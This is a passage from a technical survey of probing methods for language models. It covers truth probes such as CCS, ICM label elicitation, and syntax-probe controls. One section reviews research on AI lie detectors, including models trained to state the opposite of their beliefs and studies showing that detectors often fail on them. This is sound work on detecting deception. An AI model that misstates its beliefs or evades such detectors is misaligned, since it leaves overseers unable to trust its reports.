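Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised a related problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A probe for truth should at least handle the word "not". They trained supervised probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about animals, cities and other topics. On scientific facts, which were not in the training data, a probe on the last layer was 82.6% accurate. On negations of such facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was 40.8% accurate, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "doesn't" would have scored about 17%, so this one took some account of negation, but far too little. Adding the un-negated facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to 52.6%.

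These probes were trained with labels, so the failure is not specific to unsupervised methods. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, which sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, according to Farquhar and colleagues' summary of the results.

Their conceptual argument is that consistency cannot isolate truth even when a probe works well. Being commonly believed, for example, behaves much like being true under negation. Most people wrongly think that the colour red angers bulls, so they reject the claim that it doesn't. A model trained to predict human text is likely to represent what people commonly believe, which makes this property harder to rule out than bananas and sheds. Because common belief agrees with the truth on most questions, a probe that tracked it could still score well on an ordinary test. Only questions that most people get wrong would distinguish the two.

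### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues explain that an added word such as "Banana" can affect CCS because it can interact with the answer, so its effect doesn't cancel out even though it appears in both texts of a pair. Suppose that, along one direction, the "positive" and "negative" texts lie at 2.5 and −2.5 when they end in "Banana", but at 1.5 and −1.5 when they end in "Shed". The averages over the whole dataset are 2 and −2. Subtracting them leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for every banana pair, and −0.5 and 0.5 for every shed pair. The two texts in each pair now have exactly opposite values, as CCS requires, and the sign of the "positive" text's value depends only on the added word.

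They fix this by finding such groups first and normalising each one separately. In the example, subtracting 2.5 and −2.5 from the banana pairs and 1.5 and −1.5 from the shed pairs leaves zero. To find the groups without labels, they average the two vectors in each pair and cluster the averages. One text in each pair is true and the other false, so truth should largely cancel out of the average. The clusters should then depend little on truth, and normalising within them should not remove it.

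The table gives Mistral 7B's accuracy in per cent. The last two columns both cover true and false claims, some of them common misconceptions, but use different versions of the prompt. One asks directly whether an answer is true. The other first introduces a Professor Smith, who researches each claim carefully and avoids popular myths.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion | Claims, plain prompt | Claims, Professor Smith |
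|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 94 | 85 | 81 | 81 |
| CCS | 53 | 56 | 66 | 76 |
| CCS, normalised by cluster | 77 | 77 | 65 | 76 |
| Top component | 51 | 68 | 66 | 79 |
| Top component, normalised by cluster | 81 | 69 | 66 | 79 |

The repair recovers much of the accuracy lost to the random words, and it helps CCS with Alice. However, the average of a pair also contains the review itself, so the clustering could separate good reviews from bad ones. Normalising each cluster would then remove the feature the probe is meant to find. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this does not happen.

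The prompt has the same effect when clustering is used. Farquhar and colleagues had found the same sensitivity in Chinchilla, and argued that mentioning Professor Smith in the prompt should not affect a method that detects truth. The supervised probe is equally accurate with both prompts, so the information is present either way. Mentioning the professor apparently makes it more prominent, and CCS finds what is prominent. A researcher without labels has no way to tell which prompt to prefer.

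### What the confidence term really does

In CCS, the consistency term of the loss, which expresses the logic of negation, contributes less to accuracy than the confidence term, which was added to prevent a trivial solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term at a time. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, CCS was 87% accurate with both terms, 81% with only the confidence term, and 60% with only the consistency term. The same pattern held on four other datasets.

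Ruling out that trivial solution by other means did not restore the accuracy, so the confidence term must do something else. Schouten and Bloem show that it pushes the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. Consistency means little in a direction where all vectors are close to zero, because the probabilities of almost any two texts would add up to about one there, just as they do for two texts at 0.1 and −0.1.

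They therefore measure consistency relative to variation. One version looks for the direction θ of length one that makes this sum as negative as possible:

Σ<sub>i</sub> (θ · x<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>)(θ · x<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>)

Here x<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> and x<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> are the normalised vectors of pair *i*. A pair at 2 and −2 adds −4 to the sum, while a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 adds only −0.01. A second version divides by the total variation, so that a direction does not rank highly just because the vectors vary a lot along it. Both versions are eigenproblems, standard matrix calculations with an exact solution, so the result does not depend on random starting weights. The solution is a list of directions ranked by eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly paired vectors oppose each other along each direction.

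Where CCS was reliable, the new method matched its accuracy almost exactly. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs, while the first version of the new method scored 82%.

The ranked list is more useful as a warning that the pairs differ in more than one way. If they differ in only one, the first eigenvalue should stand out, as it did for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on datasets where CCS was unreliable. One of these was COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. The top direction scored 53%, close to guessing. Schouten and Bloem read the pairs that scored highest and lowest along this direction and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious. The second direction predicted the right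 answer 70% of the time, better than any of the 30 CCS runs.

This confirms the objection on a dataset with no planted distractor. It also shows the limit of the repair, since the eigenvalues can reveal several candidates, but establishing that the second one tracked truth required labelled answers.

### Truth in context and in character

Even a good truth direction may not measure a fixed belief in the model. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examined how probes respond to the sentences before a statement. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises are that the city is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. A probe should respond to these premises and ignore irrelevant ones.

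One study tested a close relative of CCS on Llama 2 7B. When the probe was trained on texts without premises, an unrelated premise typically moved its output 1.22 times as far as the relevant one, and a string of random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. These are ratios of small changes, because the relevant premises had little effect on this probe. But a supervised probe had similar ratios (0.90 and 1.04), even though a supporting premise raised its average output from 0.50 to 0.78. Training the CCS-like probe on texts with premises lowered its ratios to 0.67 and 0.56, so irrelevant text still typically moved its output more than half as far as a relevant premise did.

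The same study found some evidence that the directions affect the model's computation. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers pushed the hidden states of premises towards "false" along a probe's direction. The probability of conclusions that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted conclusions rose. The probes supplied these probabilities, so the experiment does not show that the model's answers changed.

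Farquhar and colleagues expected a deeper problem to remain however the method was fixed. A model can better predict text by many kinds of people if it represents what each of them believes. Those beliefs are also largely consistent, so adding more logical rules would not separate the model's own view from a character's. Burns had suggested that there would be few truth-like features, and that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, since political groups, cultures and famous people could each have an entry.

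Work on newer lie detectors, a broader family than CCS, partly supports this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

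*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but they did much worse on these 13. A judge that read the models' written reasoning stayed fairly accurate (0.82, where guessing scores 0.5), but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

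### Labels that predict one another

Another approach leaves the hidden states alone and searches for a set of answers that makes sense to the model as a whole. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximisation (ICM). Given a set of labels D, they ask how well the model can predict each label from the rest:

U(D) = α · Σ<sub>i</sub> log P( y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, all the other labelled examples ) − number of contradictions

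The model computes P by reading the other examples with their labels and predicting the next word. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, A cannot be better than B while B is better than A.

One illustration from Wen and colleagues has four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 50, their starting value.

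| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label given the rest | α × sum of logs | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −139 | 0 | −139 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The first labelling scores higher than the second because a single idea, harmlessness, explains all four labels. Labelling everything true scores even higher, because the labels are very easy to predict and the penalty is small (the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice). Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

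It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, assigns the label with the highest probability under the model, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 models.

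| Task | Trained on human or reference labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

ICM comes close to training on the reference labels for the first two tasks, and on the third it beats training on labels from crowd workers. It also identified which of two blog posts a man wrote with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

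The comparison with CCS is uneven because ICM fine-tunes the model, while CCS fits a linear probe to a frozen one. ICM's accuracy therefore measures what the model can do after a little training and reveals less about what its original hidden states contain.

ICM fails when the researcher wants labels based on a criterion the model would not apply on its own. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

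### Whether ICM escapes the objection

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues, and it rules out most of the labellings in the theorem. A random labelling of 1,000 questions satisfies the CCS loss perfectly, but no model could predict one of its labels from the other 999. ICM also needs no labels to decide which answer means "true", because the model already associates the words with their meanings.

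More than one sensible labelling can still score well. In the sun poems example, a model that read enough poems with the intended labels could presumably work out the rule, so the intended labelling is predictable and free of contradictions, yet the search settled on a different one. The search favours labellings that fit the model's own understanding of the task. As with CCS, logic plays a secondary part. Without the contradiction rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, although on the helpfulness task the search almost always gave every example the same label.

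The best evidence that ICM found truth rather than common belief is its 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Llama's training text is not public, so the model may have seen some of the answers, but the data used for Wen and colleagues' assistant was certainly not in Claude's training text. No such check is available for questions that people cannot answer. Running ICM on the tests with Alice would help here, because "whatever Alice thinks" is consistent and very easy to predict from other examples. If ICM still labelled the reviews by their actual sentiment, it would be because of the wording of the task, since consistency alone could not single out sentiment.

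## When a recovered structure shows that the model uses or knows it

Suppose an unsupervised probe has passed every check so far. Its trees for BERT match the treebank better than right-branching trees do, an untrained BERT yields much worse trees, and the extraction method has no branching bias. It is tempting to conclude that BERT knows how sentences are structured, but that conclusion needs five premises:

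1. The match comes from what the model learned in training, not from the probe.
2. The probe reads the structure itself, not something that tends to accompany it, such as how close two words are.
3. The model uses the structure when it predicts words.
4. The model's internal state can get the structure wrong, and the model then makes the corresponding errors.
5. A model with such a state knows the structure.

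Comparisons with untrained models and random scores test the first premise. Hidden states almost always contain information about the structure, so testing only for its presence reveals little. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows that, under a mild assumption, they contain just as much. The same would be true of a random network that gave different sentences different vectors. The more useful questions are how easily a procedure can extract the structure and whether the rest of the model uses it.

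### Models trained on scrambled text

A good way to test a syntax probe is to run it on a model that had no chance to learn syntax. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa models from scratch on several versions of the same books and Wikipedia articles. In one version, they shuffled every sentence so that no word stayed in its original position. In another, they shuffled the text but kept some runs of four words intact. In a third, they drew words at random according to their frequency, so that neither word order nor which words appeared together was informative, except within names, which they kept whole.

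They then trained supervised probes to find each word's head in ordinary treebank sentences. The table gives attachment scores for the more flexible of their two probes. The last column gives scores from a test without a probe, in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb when another noun separates the verb from its subject. Guessing would score 50 on this test.

| Training text | Heads, web treebank | Heads, Penn Treebank | Correct verb |
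|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, runs of four words kept | 78.0 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Fully shuffled | 69.3 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Random words | 74.2 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

A model trained on random words cannot have learned English grammar, yet a probe on it finds 80.1% of the heads in the Penn Treebank. Most of that score must come from the probe, which learned from nearly 40,000 annotated sentences and needed little from the model beyond the identity and position of each word. With a linear probe on the web treebank, the random-word model scored 65.7 and the ordinary model 66.3, although the random-word model's score varied by about seven points between runs.

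The verb test requires no training, and it separates the ordinary model from the others by at least 24 points. Not every test of this kind separates them. On sentences with randomly substituted words, the ordinary model scored 68.7 and the fully shuffled one 68.1, with large differences between runs.

An unsupervised probe cannot learn grammar from a treebank, so this explanation applies to it only weakly, through labels used to choose a layer or an attention head. Another concern is that the fully shuffled model could still learn which words tend to occur in the same sentence, and perturbed masking may measure something close to that. Extracting unlabelled trees from this model would show how much of BERT's small lead over a chain of neighbouring words depends on having seen words in order. The shuffling experiment by Taktasheva and colleagues cannot show this, because they shuffled only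 the test sentences.

### Word distance and word meaning

A probe can also match a treebank by following a surface feature. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined supervised probes like those of Chi and colleagues, which read a dependency tree from the distances between mapped hidden states. They trained the probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large.

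The probes' accuracy fell when linked words were further apart or deeper in the tree, but it hardly depended on how predictable the words were. Adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", were enough to make it drop steeply. At a distance of three words, the probes found the subject-verb link about 40 percentage points less often. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", they tended to link the verb to both "mouse" and "cat", and produced more wrong trees than right ones.

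The labels may partly explain why word distance affects trained probes, since most links in the training data join neighbouring words. But Diego-Simón and colleagues also built trees from the distances between raw hidden states, which is in effect an unsupervised probe. These trees were much less accurate overall than those from the trained probes, but matched them on the innermost clause of nested sentences, where the subject and verb are neighbours. Removing the labels therefore does not stop word distance from affecting a probe, as the trees of Hoover and colleagues had already suggested.

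Word meaning is another possible confound. In "the dog chased a cat", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs chase things. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) removed this clue in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* by replacing the content words in a treebank with others that occur in the same grammatical context elsewhere. The example might become "the theory parked a spoon", which has the same tree.

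They trained supervised probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones. With multilingual BERT, the attachment score for English fell from 74.2 to 70.4, and the losses in five languages ranged from 3.2 points in Russian to 7.3 in Arabic. With mGPT, a multilingual model that reads left to right, the losses ranged from 5.4 to 12.6 points. Some of the loss may come from faulty grammar rather than missing meaning, because human raters judged only 73% to 87% of the nonsense sentences grammatical in the three languages they checked. In an earlier study of constituents, *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022), supervised probes likewise still did well with up to two thirds of the words replaced.

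Meaning therefore explains little of what these supervised probes recover, but we can't assume the same of unsupervised ones. A supervised probe can learn to ignore meaning. Perturbed masking cannot separate grammatical influence from other kinds, and "spoon" gives BERT little help in predicting "parked". If perturbed masking kept most of its score on a nonsense treebank, its trees would be much harder to attribute to associations between particular words.

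### Encoded but not needed

A network can also carry information it has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a supervised probe to tell past from present in new sentences.

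The probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on the same amount of text with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When a similar network started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

These were small networks of a kind older than BERT, and the result does not apply directly to language models. A language model has to predict all sorts of words, and tense helps with some of them, so it is hard to think of a grammatical property that would be useless to it. But the experiment shows that a network may keep information because nothing in its training removes it. This could easily happen with the categories in BERT's clusters that are already present in its fixed word vectors.

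### Removing a structure

To find out whether a model uses a structure, a researcher can remove it and see what happens to the model's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the final layer of the smaller BERT:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every hidden state the directions that the classifier uses.
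3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does more than one point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

For a single direction w of length one, step 2 replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w

If w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along w, so linear classifiers can no longer use that direction.

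Removal can destroy more information than intended. If subjects usually come early in a sentence, a direction that identifies subjects may also carry information about position, and removing it deletes both. Removing many directions also destroys much unrelated information. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Before removal, BERT predicts 94% of the words correctly, because in this test it can see the word it has to predict.

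| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
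| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The 87-point fall for dependency links is weak evidence that the model uses them, because removing random directions causes almost as large a fall. Removing the links takes out 738 of the 768 directions, which leaves little information of any kind. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger. Removing the coarse tags causes a 32-point fall, while removing the same number of random directions causes a fall of about 4 points.

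As a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the removed property by attaching the correct label to each altered hidden state, then retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency links, so in that case the removal had also deleted other information.

Phrase boundaries are the most relevant property for unsupervised tree probes, because those probes look for phrases. A supervised probe easily recovers the boundaries from BERT's final layer, but removing them from that layer does no harm when the input words are visible. When BERT has to predict hidden words, as it did in training, accuracy falls from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and to 56.2% without phrase ends. Removing random directions instead gives 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. BERT therefore seems to make a little use of the boundaries in its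 final layer. It may use them more in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, and it may also store them in a form that remains after linear directions are removed.

### How good a control random directions are

Comparing the effect of removing a probe's directions with that of removing random ones is a weak test of whether the model uses what the probe found. If a few directions account for most of the variation among hidden states, removing them changes those states far more than removing random directions does, whatever information they carry. Any probe that relies on them will therefore appear important.

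In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models small tree diagrams with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two nodes. They trained supervised probes to read the distance between nodes and each node's depth from the hidden states. When they removed the six dimensions that the probes used from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on problems it had previously solved fell sharply.

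Before training the probes, however, Dawes and colleagues had reduced the hidden states to the ten directions of greatest variation, which in most layers accounted for about 90% of the variation. Six dimensions from within those ten will usually account for a large share of the total, whereas six random dimensions out of several thousand account for well under 1%. They therefore included a stricter control, removing the six directions of greatest variation in the model's written reasoning. This lowered accuracy about as much as removing the probe's dimensions did. The probe's dimensions clearly affect the model's accuracy, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the tree information in them is the cause.

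The evidence from less artificial tasks is weaker still. On school mathematics problems, where a language model had judged which solution steps depended on which, removing the distance dimensions lowered the same model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for removing random ones. A chat model of the same size lost 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random dimensions. These figures cover only problems that the model had originally solved, so any change in correctness could only lower accuracy.

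In a third task, the model correctly answered 33 of 82 questions about common ancestors in a tree before the removal. Afterward, it still answered 17 of those 33 correctly, compared with 24 after random removal. But it also correctly answered 16 of the 49 questions it had previously gotten wrong, so its overall accuracy did not change.

### Altering a structure

Altering a structure is a better test of whether a model uses it than removing it. Any damage can make predictions worse, but it is unlikely to change them in the particular way that a rule of grammar predicts. Millière describes an experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's hidden states to mark a word as inside or outside a relative clause. BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs then shifted as English grammar requires. The researchers used labelled examples to find the relevant directions in the hidden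 states.

Methods that use no labels can find the components for such a test. In another study that Millière reviews, Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small model, to find the features that influenced its choice of verb. Fewer than 100 components explained much of its behaviour. Some detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of a phrase that separates subject and verb, and the model carried the subject's number to the end of that phrase. The autoencoders used no grammatical labels, but the researchers chose pairs of sentences that differed in the relevant way, which is a form of indirect supervision.

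It is less obvious how to alter an induced tree, because the tree is not stored in any one direction. Perturbed masking already intervenes on the model by hiding words. If hiding "chased" changes the prediction for "cat", BERT was using "chased" to predict "cat". This is evidence that BERT uses the individual words, but not that it uses the tree, which comes from an algorithm the researcher runs afterwards. The noise test by Murty and colleagues comes closer, since it compares words inside and outside an induced phrase at the same distance. Researchers could go further by weakening the attention between two words that the tree links and checking whether predictions that depend on that link worsen more than others.

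### Errors that belong to the model

The fourth premise concerns whether a state can be wrong. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) lists the possibility of error, along with information and use, as one of three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property.

In one of Harding's examples, BERT has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the hidden state to mark "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving everything else alone, should make BERT accept the sentence. Misrepresentation explains failures like this one, while information and use explain a model's successes.

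Millière matches each criterion to a kind of experiment. A successful probe is evidence that a state carries information, worse performance after removing that information is evidence that the model uses it, and better performance after correcting the state is evidence that the state was a misrepresentation. Giulianelli and colleagues ran the third kind of experiment in 2018 on an older recurrent network. Where the network had chosen the wrong verb form, they adjusted its activations to move a supervised probe's prediction towards the correct grammatical number, and the network then chose the correct form more often.

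Comparing an unsupervised probe's trees with the model's behavior can help explain mismatches with a treebank. Suppose the induced tree for "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" links "are" to "cabinet". The error may come from the probe or from the model. If the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" in sentences where the tree makes this mistake, and a lower one in the others, the error probably comes from the model. If which verb is more likely does not vary with the tree, the tree does not describe whatever determines the verb.

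Evidence suggests that many such mistakes come from the probe rather than the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that one of their supervised probes did worse when the intervening noun agreed with the subject in number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", even though earlier work they cite found that this kind of agreement makes language models more confident in the correct verb.

### What it takes to know

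Even a state that meets all three criteria belongs to a component of the model, not to the whole model. Harding deliberately leaves aside what the whole system represents, and treats the criteria as important building blocks, not a full definition. The fifth premise, that a model with such a state knows the structure, therefore needs a separate argument, and philosophers disagree about how much is required.

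On the least demanding view, a system represents whatever it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, on this view, nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world, and a good probe is direct evidence that it does. This standard is too weak for syntax, because a printed sentence would also count as representing its own syntax tree.

Other accounts keep the requirement of use but drop or change the rest. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers whether a model's answers get worse as the belief a probe identified becomes less accurate, and treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* also objects to Harding's tying of representation to a particular task. This is hard to avoid in practice, because an experiment can only show that a model uses a structure for the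 task it tests. For example, BERT might need phrases to choose a verb but not to judge whether a review is positive.

An opposing view holds that systematically correct behaviour is enough for knowledge. We say people know a language because they speak it and can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, without inspecting their neurons. By this standard, GPT-2 knew a good deal of grammar. Millière reports that it preferred the grammatical sentence in 81.5% of pairs on a broad test, while individual people agreed with the expected answer 88.6% of the time.

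Behavioural tests have an advantage over probing here. In the scrambled-text experiment, the models' verb choices showed which ones had not learned grammar, though some of those models scored nearly full marks on the supervised probes. But the choice of test matters. After further training on ordinary text, the model first trained on fully shuffled text was on average only 3.3 points worse than the normal one on a set of standard language tasks. Evidently, these tasks require little knowledge of word order, or a model can learn it during the further training.

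A poor result can also mislead. Millière describes a study in which large models did worse than chance on deeply nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...". The human subjects had received training and feedback, but the models hadn't. When Lampinen gave the model Chinchilla a few examples first, it did better than people, who were near chance on their first attempts at the hardest sentences.

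If knowing grammar means reliably following its rules, a model's behaviour can show that it knows grammar, and probes are unnecessary. But this behaviour would not show that the model knows a *tree*, because various internal mechanisms could produce the same sentences. The network that Marks and colleagues examined handles agreement by carrying the subject's number past the intervening words, which need not involve a tree of the whole sentence. A claim about a particular internal structure requires evidence from inside the model, and behavioural tests can then check predictions based on that structure.

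### When the probe finds nothing

A probe's failure to find a structure also doesn't show that the model lacks it. An unsupervised probe usually combines all the dimensions of a hidden state in a fixed way, and the structure may occupy only a few of them.

Suppose ten of BERT's 768 dimensions mark phrase boundaries. Two neighbouring words differ by 1 in each of these dimensions if a boundary separates them, and by 0 otherwise. In the other 758 dimensions, the differences are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A boundary then adds 10 to the squared distance between the words, but the random part averages 758 and typically varies by about 39. If we compared a pair of words separated by a boundary with a pair that wasn't, the separated pair would have the larger distance only about 57% of the time. A probe that had learned to read only the ten boundary dimensions would always tell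 the two pairs apart.

Something like this probably happens in real models. Kim and colleagues recovered far more of XLNet's verb phrases with a distance learned from labelled trees than with their fixed distances. A researcher who used only the fixed distances could easily have concluded that XLNet does not represent most verb phrases.

A supervised probe can miss a structure too. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that a linear probe will distort any structure the model stores along a curved surface, and that a different prompt might make the structure easier to read. If a probe does no better than chance, it follows only that the model isn't using the information in a form the probe can read. Elazar and colleagues say more broadly that the model cannot be using the information, but the layers of a language model are not limited to linear operations, so they could use information that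 a linear probe misses.

A negative result is informative when the same method has succeeded on a model known to contain the structure. Durrani and colleagues ran this kind of check on clustering when they trained BERT to tag parts of speech and then found far more clusters that matched parts of speech. For trees, a researcher could train a model until its hidden states clearly encoded the treebank's phrases and then run the unsupervised probe on it. If the probe recovered those phrases but found none in an ordinary model, and the ordinary model also failed behavioural tests that depend on phrases, that would be good reason to think the ordinary model had not learned them.
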